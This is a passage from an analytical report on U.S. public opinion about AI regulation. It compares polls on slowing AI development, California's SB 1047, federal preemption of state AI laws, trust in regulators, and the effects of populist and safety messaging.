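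Democrats were also less supportive when the federal government would do the testing. Their support fell from 72% for a bill requiring companies to test their models to 56% for testing by government experts, although the wording differed in other ways. Republican support fell less, from 72% to 65%. Some Democrats may have been reacting to who was running the government.

### Slowing down or stopping: two polls from September 2026

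In a national YouGov poll for CBS News in September 2026, 55% of adults said American AI companies should slow down or stop development. In a national Quinnipiac University poll that month, 77% said so. Hendrix prints both questions.

| | CBS News/YouGov | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 16–18 | September 24–27 |
| Adults surveyed | 2,051 | 1,202 |
| What companies would slow or stop | AI research and development | "Powerful AI systems" |
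| Condition attached to slowing or stopping | None | "Until their safety can be evaluated" |
| Stop | 12% | 30% |
| Slow down | 43% | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Go faster | 7% | 5% |

Chance can't explain the 22-point difference, since the combined margin of error is about 4 points. A sudden change in opinion is also unlikely, because the polls were six days apart and both came after the best-known events of that month, Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace and President Trump's refusal.

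The wording is the most likely cause. Quinnipiac gave a reason for slowing down or stopping, which was to evaluate the systems' safety first, but none for continuing. CBS gave no reason for any of its answer options. Quinnipiac could have balanced its question by adding "so that the United States stays ahead of China" to the option of moving faster.

The condition also changed what "stop" meant. In the CBS poll, it meant ending AI development with no date for starting again, while Quinnipiac's respondents could have had a pause of a few months in mind. Given that difference, it is unsurprising that two and a half times as many people chose "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* concluded from its own poll that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Quinnipiac figures don't really contradict that, since many of the 30% who chose "stop" might have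 opposed a permanent halt.

Quinnipiac also asked only about "powerful" systems. Someone could support AI research into new medicines and still want companies to hold back their strongest models, but the CBS question didn't let respondents say so. The polls may also have reached different people, so the wording may not account for all 22 points. A pollster could test this by asking each question to a random half of the same sample.

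In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Quinnipiac did not publish its answers to this question by party. The 27-point gap in the CBS poll is far larger than any partisan gap on testing or the off switch in the June survey, but the CBS poll came three months later, after a summer of AI security incidents.

### The rival polls on SB 1047

Polls on California's SB 1047 in 2024 show how much poll sponsors can shift results through question wording. Over about three months, polled support for the bill among likely California voters ranged from 28% to 77%.

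The highest of these figures came from a poll that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned in May, as The American Prospect reported. According to David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), 77% of 800 likely voters supported the proposal, including 82% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans. Respondents heard that companies would have to test for risks such as biological weapons or a shutdown of the power grid and add reasonable safeguards, but they heard no objections to the proposal.

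The lowest support came from a poll that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted in August, just before the final votes. Rosenblatt (2024) reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* that 28% of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46% opposed it. Respondents had first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. They then read that the bill would create a new state agency, that "small startup companies" might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave and take jobs with them. The description left out the safety tests and the dangers they were meant to address.

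Scott Wiener called the Chamber's survey a push poll, meaning one designed to change opinions rather than measure them, and said that it described "a made-up bill". The Chamber replied that the question came from the bill's own language on penalties. The Chamber had a point about the size of the fines, but the bill's $100 million floor on training costs would have excluded most small startups.

In July 2024, in one of several polls it ran, the AI Policy Institute told California voters what each side argued about SB 1047 and found 59% in favor and 20% opposed (*California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*). The full results, in the *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), show support from 71% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans.

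After critics objected to the AI Policy Institute's questions, the institute wrote a new set in September with Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center who was skeptical of regulating AI. The resulting poll is probably the fairest of the group, because each side could remove the other's loaded phrases. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

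| Poll of likely California voters, 2024 | Who backed it | What people heard | Support for SB 1047 | Democratic support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May | Co-sponsor of the bill | Only the case for it | 77% | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Advocate of regulation | Both sides' arguments | 59% | 71% |
| Rosenblatt, August | Promoted by an opponent of the bill | Only the case against it | 28% | Not published |
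| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | Advocate and critic together | Arguments agreed by both | 62% | 68% |

In the same month, a co-sponsor of the bill paid for a nationwide YouGov poll of registered voters. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% wanted Governor Newsom to sign the bill. Most of them lived outside California and would not have faced the local costs that opponents warned about.

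The claim by Wiener's office that polls had shown "overwhelming, bipartisan support" is fair only for the polls that left out opponents' arguments. Democratic support was large in every poll with a published figure. Republican support ranged from 73% with favorable wording to 53% in the joint poll and 44% in the institute's July poll, where 33% of Republicans were opposed.

The joint poll also asked a question that named each side's backers. The listed supporters included most of the state legislature, Elon Musk and a large union. The listed critics included two Democrats, Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, who was then mayor of San Francisco. On this question, 50% of Democrats sided with the bill's supporters, down from the 68% who had backed the bill in the first question. The Republican figure fell much less, from 53% to 47%. Some Democrats may have been following leaders they trusted, but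 the arguments changed along with the names.

### Whether people know what they are approving

Skeptics can take these swings as a sign that the polls measure very little. On this view, most people know little about the laws and approve of anything called safety, so a figure of 80% reflects the appeal of the word "safety".

Some evidence suggests that people support safety rules without having thought much about how they would work. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of adults supported making AI companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. In the same survey, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted Anthropic or the government more to judge whether a model was safe. People can be unaware of that dispute and still have sensible views on disclosure, but if over half can't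 say who should judge safety, they probably haven't thought much about how the tests would work. The popularity of an off switch that was left undefined also suggests this.

Support varies among safety measures, though, which suggests that respondents weren't reacting only to the word "safety." In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, Democratic support for three kinds of testing or review before release ranged from 56% to 72%. In the Verasight survey, 89% supported disclosure, while 80% supported the stricter measure of letting the federal government block a risky system. Strong support was also lower for the stricter measure, at 45% compared with 55%.

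Democrats' preference for guardrails over a ban also suggests some judgment, but only weakly, because people who know little about a subject often pick the option that sounds more moderate, as guardrails do here. The University of Maryland's figures on audits hardly changed between surveys, which could mean that people have a settled opinion or that they answered without much thought both times.

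Gallup found that 30% of people who wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% of those who wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible. This consistency between people's policy answers and their broader view of the technology suggests that they meant what they said, and is harder to explain as a reflex.

A survey could test this directly by describing the same duty to two random groups, calling it a "safety requirement" for one and a "reporting requirement" for the other. A third group could be asked about an invented rule with "safety" in its name and no useful content. If the invented rule drew nearly as much support as mandatory testing, the skeptics would be largely right.

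People can have a real preference about a law's aim without knowing its details. Few could explain how regulators test a new drug, but most would object if the testing stopped. The polls are good evidence that Democrats want somebody to check powerful AI systems before release. They reveal little about whether the law should start at 10^26 operations, how large a fine should be or whether disclosure is enough. Opinion on a particular bill is also easy to change when people know little about it, as the SB 1047 polls showed.

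### Arguments about cost, innovation and China

Opponents of the laws say that rules cost money, slow innovation and help China. Pollsters have tested the innovation argument most often, and a majority usually still supports regulation when the question mentions it. In the Demand Progress poll, 79% of registered voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe. When asked about a trade-off, 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress", and 24% preferred faster progress with less oversight. The two questions also differ in other ways, so the mention of slower progress may not explain the whole 22-point drop.

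In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In a Fox News poll that May, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But "protecting the public" is a very favorable description of regulation, so the wording may have raised support.

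The AI Policy Institute told respondents that cybersecurity requirements could burden companies with expensive compliance, and 65% of Democrats and 71% of Republicans still supported them. It also warned respondents that a bill to protect whistleblowers could lead to costly legal disputes, and 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported the bill. AI companies would pay in both cases, which many voters may not mind and some may welcome.

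It is harder to tell how Democrats weigh safety against competition with China, because most care about both. In the Change Research survey, 53% of Democrats thought it was worth trying to keep America's lead in AI over China, compared with 80% of Republicans. In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important goal for the government, as Labow reports, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders. However, respondents rated each goal separately rather than choosing between them.

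The institute's June survey came closer to a real trade-off. It asked whether the government should focus on reviewing advanced models for safety or on helping companies develop AI quickly, after an introduction that mentioned staying ahead of foreign competitors. Among Democrats, 74% chose review and 18% chose speed. Support was lower for working with other countries on shared safety standards, where the question included a warning that China might "continue developing AI without restrictions". Democrats favored the idea 55% to 28%, and Republicans 49% to 33%. The warning also mentioned foreign influence over American companies, so it was not only about China.

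Opponents can fairly reply that a campaign is very different from a single sentence in a questionnaire. Voters would hear the case against a law many times, from people they know or admire, and with examples more relevant to their own lives than "slower innovation". Despite its faults, the Chamber's poll suggests that warning about jobs leaving the state would be more persuasive than citing burdens on companies.

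But supporters would campaign too. When the joint SB 1047 poll set out both sides' arguments at greater length, 61% of Democrats agreed more with the supporters and 24% with the opponents. Democratic support had been 7 points higher in the poll's first question. The opponents' arguments, which a critic of the bill had helped write, were about concentrated power in the AI industry, present-day harms and leaving long-term risks to Washington. They did not cover effects on Democrats' own jobs, taxes or bills.

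## Who should make the rules: states, Washington or the companies

Many Democrats want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it will do so effectively. In February 2026, 74% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively. The Annenberg Public Policy Center began a survey the same day and found that 77% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The two figures add up to 151%, so at least about half of Democrats must have held both views.

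Who writes the rules matters for those voters. States, Congress and the White House have been fighting over that since May 2025, when House Republicans first voted for preemption. Preemption is a federal measure that stops states from passing or enforcing their own laws on a subject.

### The preemption fight

On May 22, 2025, the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a ten-year ban on state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems, except those that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. LawAI, a legal think tank, later said the ban would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

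Senators then rewrote the ban so that states could keep regulating AI if they gave up some federal funding. Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025) objected that this would force states to choose between broadband money and AI safety. But on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, a vote that the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* called overwhelming.

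Republicans tried again that autumn. In September, Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington State introduced a bill for a moratorium on state AI laws. In November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual military bill that Congress almost always passes. Some Republicans objected, including Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

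The Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, avoided taking a position. He said on December 1 that the matter "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Republicans soon dropped the provision from the defense bill. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports.

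Trump signed an executive order on December 11 instead. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so this one relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted wherever it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

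No court has settled that argument. Colorado's act was the obvious test case because the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over it. But in May 2026, before any judge ruled, the state replaced the act with a milder law.

By the end of November 2026, Congress had still not passed a preemption law. The leading bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal mainly with transparency and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set conditions on their own purchases.

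Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and Trahan is already rewriting the bill. On November 19 she called for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal law would survive and the federal law would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide which laws are more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is easy to compare with California's 15 days, but ranking one whole law against another is much harder.

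### What voters said while Congress argued

Both sides paid for polls during the fight, and each got a result it could use.

| Poll | Who commissioned it | What respondents judged | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights, May 2025 | Common Sense Media, opposed to preemption | The ten-year ban in the budget bill | 59% opposed | Not published | 50% opposed |
| YouGov, November 2025 | Institute for Family Studies, opposed | Adding a block on state AI rules to a military bill | 57% opposed | 70% opposed (Harris voters) | 43% opposed (Trump voters) |
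| Morning Consult, November 22–24, 2025 | TechNet, an industry group in favor | One national policy or 50 state policies | 75% for one national policy | 72% | 76% |
| Tavern Research, November 24–25, 2025 | Demand Progress, opposed | Whether states should be allowed to make AI laws | 52% said yes | 57% | 47% |
| Morning Consult, December 17–19, 2025 | Tech Oversight, a critic of large technology companies | Whether states should be able to pass AI laws | 57% said yes | Not published | Not published |

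The earliest poll in the table appeared a week after the House vote. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, commissioned it from the polling firm Echelon Insights while leading a coalition of 77 organizations against the ban. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 59% of 1,022 voters opposed putting the ban in the budget bill, and that Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. It gives no figure for Democrats. If Republicans made up 40% of the sample, about 65% of the other voters must have been opposed.

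Other results from that poll are less useful. For example, 81% agreed that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", but that question was worded like a campaign slogan. The ban was also unusually easy to dislike, because it would have lasted ten years and offered no federal rules in return. Someone who opposed it might accept a shorter ban that came with a national safety law.

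The Institute for Family Studies is a conservative think tank, so its findings are a useful check on those of progressive groups. In its November poll, 57% of voters opposed adding preemption to the defense bill and 19% supported it. The institute wrote that majorities in every demographic group were opposed, but among Trump voters only 43% were opposed, with 25% in favor and 32% unsure. The question mentioned a "military spending bill", so some respondents may have objected to putting AI policy in a defense bill without having a firm view on state laws.

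Demand Progress led a coalition of more than 250 groups that opposed putting preemption of state AI laws in the defense bill. Its most quoted result comes from *Poll* (2025), a Tavern Research survey of 2,257 likely voters. Among Democrats, 61% said they would be less likely to back their own Democratic member of Congress if that member supported a bill to stop states from regulating AI, and 15% said they would be more likely.

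The full questionnaire, Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), shows that Tavern began this question by telling people the bill came mainly from "Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress". Two questions earlier, Tavern had asked, without mentioning Trump or either party, about a member of Congress who supported such a bill. On that version, 47% of Democrats said they were less likely to vote for the member and 28% more likely. Trump's name probably explains much of the 14-point difference, though the later question also specified a Democratic member and offered fewer answers.

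The same list of questions shows that Tavern asked this question only of people who had described themselves as Democrats, which undermines another claim in the announcement, that 68% of independents felt the same way. The "independents" must be a small group of these respondents whom Tavern classified differently on some other measure, so they can't represent independent voters in general.

TechNet, a network of technology executives, ran a poll that same week with the opposite headline result. According to TechNet's *New Poll* (2025), 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans wanted a single national AI policy. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) shows that respondents had to choose between one national policy and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", and could not answer "both" or "not sure". When first asked, 71% chose the national policy. Respondents then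 answered a long series of questions about China, struggling startups and more than 1,000 state bills. Only one of those questions mentioned an argument for state action. When asked again, 75% chose the national policy.

Morning Consult conducted that survey, and less than a month later it conducted another for Tech Oversight. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 57% of registered voters thought states should be able to pass AI laws "so they can address local needs and concerns", while 24% wanted to prohibit such laws "so that companies don't face a patchwork of regulations". The question mentioned that Trump had just signed an order restricting state laws, which may have influenced some Democrats' answers. But the two results are compatible, because people may want a national policy and still want their own state to be free to act. In the Echelon poll, 73% wanted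 both the states and the federal government to regulate AI.

Tavern asked about that arrangement directly, offering respondents a choice between a single national standard that states could not exceed and a minimum federal standard that they could. Democrats preferred the minimum standard by 61% to 24%. Republicans preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%, even though more of them had earlier said that states should be allowed to make AI laws than said they should not. Tavern also asked about a federal law with transparency requirements for major AI companies, similar to the trade that Congress has since considered. Even with such a law, 64% of Democrats wanted states to keep the right to add rules, and 22% thought it would make sense to stop them.

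Those two questions came near the end, after Tavern had asked several times about Trump, congressional Republicans and the defense bill, which could have hardened Democrats' answers. By then, only about two-thirds of the original sample was still answering. But question order alone is unlikely to explain a 37-point lead among Democrats.

### Regulating AI and regulating business

Tavern also asked respondents whether they worried more that the U.S. government would regulate AI too much or not enough, and asked a nearly identical question about business in general.

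| Greater worry | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government will not regulate AI enough | 71% | 62% | 9 points |
| The government will regulate AI too much | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| The government will not regulate business enough | 65% | 25% | 40 points |
| The government will regulate business too much | 27% | 61% | 34 points |

The 9-point gap on AI is probably too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, but it is less than a quarter of the 40-point gap on business. The gap is smaller on AI because Republicans were 37 points more likely to worry about too little regulation of AI than of business, while Democrats were only 6 points more likely.

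Both questions were about the same government in the same survey, so Trump's presidency can't easily explain why Republicans answered them so differently. The order of the questions may have contributed to the difference, because Tavern had just asked whether technology companies could be trusted on safety and whether they had too much influence. But Eichen and colleagues had found the same thing in their April 2025 poll, where, contrary to their expectations, the usual partisan divide over regulating business did not carry over to AI.

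The parties disagree again over who should be in charge. In the Tavern survey, 87% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans wanted developers to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models, a gap of 5 points. The gap was 23 points on whether states should be free to go beyond a federal minimum. A politician who cites the first result as evidence of bipartisan support for preemption, or for stopping it, is misreading it, because that question was not about preemption.

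### Trust in regulators

Democrats may prefer state power more because of who runs the federal government than because of the states themselves. In a Pew survey of 3,605 adults in March 2025, 36% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, according to Anderson and Bishop. More Democrats trusted the European Union (54%) than the United States, while a third of Republicans trusted the EU. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China.

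Few Americans are likely to have followed the EU's AI rules closely, so the European figure probably reflects Democrats' feelings about Europe more than their judgment of the rules. The parties divide in a similar way over working with other countries. In a Fox News (2026) poll from May, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act independently.

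Pew's February 2026 survey is better evidence about the cause of the distrust, because Pew asked the same questions in 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

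Republicans were more skeptical of the government than Democrats by 16 points under Biden, and Democrats were more skeptical by 13 points under Trump. This shift is what we would expect if people are judging the administration in power. Part of the 20-point rise in Democrats' doubt about the government may come from a gloomier view of AI in general, since their doubt about companies also rose, though by only 6 points.

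54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in federal regulation of AI when their own party held the White House, so Trump can't be the reason for that. Some may have thought that Congress was too slow or divided to act, or that officials didn't understand the technology. Others may have thought that industry lobbyists would get their way whoever was president.

Democrats do support some forms of federal regulation. In a University of Maryland survey, 81% of Democrats favored requiring AI programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them. Voters in political battlegrounds have also overwhelmingly supported a new federal agency to monitor and regulate AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*. However, the AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that Democrats were less keen on tests by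 government experts than on a bill requiring companies to test their own models. The most likely explanation is that most Democrats want federal rules but many have long doubted Washington's ability to write good ones, and that Trump has made those doubts considerably worse.

Voters also see institutions in Washington differently. In TechNet's November 2025 poll, 49% wanted Congress to make decisions on AI law and 17% wanted the president to. In Tech Oversight's December poll, 36% trusted the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and 39% did not trust it at all. Neither sponsor published these answers by party.

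Voters are not especially attached to the states either. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, which had no advocacy group behind it, 28% said the technology industry itself should oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation, Balara reported. Since only a quarter chose the states, the majorities who say that states "should be allowed" to pass AI laws seem more unwilling to rule out such laws than eager to see them passed.

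Some of the 28% who chose the industry may not trust it much. Fox made people pick one overseer from a short list, and someone who thinks only engineers understand AI could choose the industry despite doubting its motives. In the Tavern survey a few weeks earlier, 70% of likely voters, including 78% of Democrats, distrusted AI companies to put enough weight on safety. Fox gave no party figures for its question, so it's unclear how many of the 28% were Democrats.

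### The case for one national standard

The usual argument for preemption is that companies can't follow 50 different laws, and that small firms without large legal departments would suffer most. In TechNet's poll, 69% agreed that a single standard was important so that startups could compete with bigger companies. The argument is reasonable for AI regulation as a whole, since state bills cover subjects as different as chatbots and hiring software. It is weaker for frontier safety rules, because these fall mainly on a few very large developers and differ little between California and New York.

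Advocates of a national standard also object to one state setting policy for people who cannot vote out its legislators. TechNet found that 60% agreed that large states "like California or Texas" should not control AI development for the whole country. Some of the dangers these laws address, such as biological weapons and attacks on power grids, are also national security problems, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons laboratories that no state can match.

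Some Democrats make this case themselves. In June 2026 Trahan and Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would have given frontier developers federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers, and provided for independent organizations to verify their work, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains. Trahan said the threats to national security, safety and jobs were already growing and the draft addressed them "without smothering American innovation". Two other Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, joined her in sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce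 Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

Outside verification is the best argument for their approach. SB 53 requires no audit, so a federal law could be stricter on frontier developers than the state laws it displaces. LawAI opposed the June draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* took a similar position on the later bill. The group, which advocates AI safety rules, objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

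Other House Democrats rejected the June draft the day it came out. Their commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be a basis for talks. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that Lieu told reporters he shared Trahan's sense of urgency but that a bill needed a real consensus. He promised Jeffries a Democratic plan by the end of the year. Few of these Democrats object to national rules, and they disagree mostly over how much state power to give up for them.

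Trahan's move from a three-year suspension to a floor brings her closer to what Democratic voters told Tavern they wanted. It also denies the industry much of what it hoped to gain, since any state could still pass a stricter law that companies would have to follow. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argues that preemption can't pass without a bipartisan compromise. Republicans who want preemption to end the patchwork have little reason to accept a floor, and any bill that passes Congress will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

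## Arguments against big tech and how they compare with arguments from safety

Democrats who support regulating AI often give different reasons. Some attack the billionaires who own technology companies, while others warn about dangerous AI models, lost jobs or harm to children. Pollsters and strategists have tested these arguments on voters, and attacks on billionaires did well in some tests and poorly in others. The messages that did best usually promised protection from a specific harm.

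### Populism, safety, jobs and children

Populist framing presents AI regulation as a conflict between ordinary people and a wealthy, powerful technology elite. Warning that AI will eliminate jobs, or criticizing one company for a careless release, is populist only when the argument adds that a small group is making the decisions and taking the gains while everyone else is left worse off.

Safety framing presents regulation as protection against serious accidents, misuse or loss of human control. It doesn't depend on blaming powerful companies or their owners. If a public university owned the world's most powerful AI model and gave away the profits, a populist would have little to object to, but the model might still help somebody make a biological weapon.

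Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats in the Senate, has used both arguments against big tech and arguments from safety. In October 2025 his minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee published a populist report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*. It names Elon Musk, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos among the investors behind AI and warns that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff got that number by asking ChatGPT to go through federal job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do, and they conceded that "no one knows exactly what will happen".

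The report proposes economic remedies, including a 32-hour work week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and a requirement that large corporations give workers at least 20% of their stock. None of the nine remedies in its summary deals with testing AI models or reporting incidents.

In December 2025, Sanders called for a national moratorium on building data centers. In a video quoted by Common Dreams, he asked whether "these multibillionaires" were losing sleep over what AI would do to working families. He wrote in a post reproduced by Futurism that the pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up" and spread the benefits beyond "the 1%". *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025) reports that he also mentioned employment and children's development, so even this speech wasn't purely populist. In March 2026, he and New York Democratic representative Alexandria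 Ocasio-Cortez launched a bill for a moratorium. Fortune (2026) reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea.

Sanders's statement before talks between President Trump and Xi Jinping that May was closer to pure safety framing and didn't dwell on billionaires. He wanted scientists to agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous behavior and governments to work toward a treaty banning superintelligence, an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to escape human control (Senator Sanders's office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*).

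Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, shares Sanders's worry about jobs but doesn't treat the companies as enemies. "The biggest thing is coming up with a plan" to retrain people, he told an interviewer in September 2025, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook* (2025). Moderate House Democrats had built their own strategy around middle-class workers two months earlier. *Kelly Releases AI for America*, from the senator's office, proposes a federal fund for workers and infrastructure as the center of his plan, with contributions from leading AI companies. Sanders would also make the companies pay, but Kelly asks them to be "good partners" and assumes they and their workers can prosper together.

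Arguments about children lead to different rules, such as age checks, time limits and bans on companion chatbots for minors. The arguments can be populist if the speaker accuses companies of profiting from lonely teenagers, but they work just as well without that accusation.

Some Republicans also make populist arguments about AI. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri told a conservative conference in September 2025 that AI would create a caste system in which "tech barons" grew richer while machines displaced truckers and cashiers (UnHerd, 2025). Much of that resembles Sanders's rhetoric. But Hawley's main target was transhumanism, the idea of using technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. He said it "rejects the common man's worth" (Senator Hawley's office's *Senator Hawley Warns 'AI Threatens the Working Man' at NatCon5* (2025)), an argument few Democrats make.

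Hawley's legislation goes beyond the economy. The bills his office listed alongside a June 2026 op-ed, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (Hawley, 2026), include one on AI's effects on jobs, one on personal data and one called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Like Sanders, he has both attacked a technology elite and addressed the dangers of the technology itself.

### What Blue Rose Research tested

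The most widely quoted evidence for populist framing comes from Blue Rose Research, Democratic pollster David Shor's firm. The firm's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* combines several surveys with a separate set of message tests. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports results from December 2025 and March 2026 together, without saying they came from different surveys.

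Blue Rose surveyed 6,265 people on December 8 and 9, 2025, and published results on the economy but not on AI. 64% said "things in America are rigged for the elite", while 26% said things were mostly fair. Blue Rose asked about AI in January and March 2026. In March, 58% wanted the government to prioritize helping workers displaced by AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits, while 20% preferred incentives for innovation, even if jobs disappeared.

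Those ordinary poll questions measure what people already think, whereas a message test measures whether hearing an argument changes their answers. Blue Rose shows messages to members of online panels and estimates how much each one increases support for a Democratic candidate. In the simplest such experiment, randomly chosen participants see the message, and then all participants say how they would vote. If 48% of those who didn't see it back the Democrat and 49.9% of those who did, the message has an effect of 1.9 points. Blue Rose also gives each message a percentile, which ranks it against others the firm has tested.

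Effects that small are hard to measure. In May 2026 Blue Rose Research tested 21 messages about gas prices on 5,474 people (*New Research on Gas Prices*, 2026). If it had split them evenly into 21 message groups and one comparison group, each would have held about 250 people, and the margin of error on the difference between two groups would have been about 9 points. Distinguishing a 1.9-point effect from a 0.6-point effect by simple comparison would take more than 11,000 people per group. Blue Rose can get more precise estimates by showing each person several messages, accounting for how they voted before, and combining results across tests. But it doesn't publish its full method, so outsiders can't check how much precision this adds.

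For its AI report, the firm pooled experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos from January 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that "AI-specific populism" raised support for Democrats more than any other topic. The report plots each video as a dot on a chart but gives no figure for the size of the effect.

The published sample script first predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years while "mega-corporations" keep the profits. It then promises a guaranteed new job, income protection up to $250,000, free health care and protection from losing one's home, all at the expense of corporations and billionaires. It attacks the other side with the line "They work for the bots. We work for you." The test can't show whether viewers who moved toward the Democrats were reacting to the portrayal of corporations as villains, the frightening forecast or the promise of income protection.

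Blue Rose Research did publish effect sizes in another presentation the same month, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, &amp; Pollution* (2026), made for the climate coalition America Is All In. The presentation tested arguments that Democratic candidates for governor might use.

| Message about AI | Change in support, in points | Percentile among tested messages |
|---|---|---|
| Require human oversight of decisions on health care, job applications and legal rights | +1.9 | 95th |
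| Protect people from AI scams, fake voices and deepfakes | +1.7 | 92nd |
| Protect artists and writers from having their work copied | +1.3 | 69th |
| Put children's safety first, with age checks and no companion bots | +1.3 | 68th |
| Stand up to Trump and "Big Tech Billionaires" over data centers | +0.6 | 30th |
| Stand up to Big Tech over data centers that raise local costs | +0.6 | 28th |
| Use AI to prepare for extreme weather | +0.4 | 20th |

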